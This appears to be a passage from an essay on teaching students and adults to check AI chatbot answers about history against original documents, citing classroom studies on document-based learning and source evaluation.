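Teachers can train students to check AI accounts against original documents, without any change to the AI system. Sand's paragraph from Setsuko's diary would suit such a lesson. Students read Gemini Pro's answer about the typist in the cave and write down what they have learned. Then they get the diary entry, mark each statement in the answer as supported by the entry, contradicted by it or missing from it, and discuss why the invented version sounded convincing. The exercise covers inventions, omissions and flattening in an hour, and every student reads an original document.

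No controlled trial of such a lesson is known, but there is evidence for teaching with documents. Avishag Reisman's *Reading Like a Historian* (2012) describes a six-month study of 236 students in five San Francisco high schools. Some classes got a background lesson and then worked through conflicting documents to answer a question, while others had their usual history lessons. The document classes did better on historical thinking, reading comprehension and recall of facts. This suggests that students can study history in more depth without learning fewer facts. However, the classes were not assigned at random, and the document classes had specially trained teachers and carefully shortened documents.

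People can also learn to check sources. In a 2022 field study of 499 American high school students, Sam Wineburg and colleagues gave some classes six lessons on leaving an unfamiliar website to look it up on other sites. Those students became better at judging websites than students in ordinary classes. The method only partly works for chatbots, because a chatbot's answer has no owner to look up and the other sites may have copied one another.

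If the teacher in a comparison lesson always picks chatbot answers that are wrong, students may conclude that chatbots are useless, which they will soon discover is false. The lesson should include some accurate answers too, and the test afterwards should measure whether students can tell which answers are accurate. A follow-up a month later should record whether they open documents when they aren't being marked on it.

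Lessons like this take time that many history courses don't have, and they reach only people still at school. For someone Marta's age, a public library could offer the same lesson in an evening, with a printed chatbot answer, a copy of the trial file and a volunteer who can read the handwriting.
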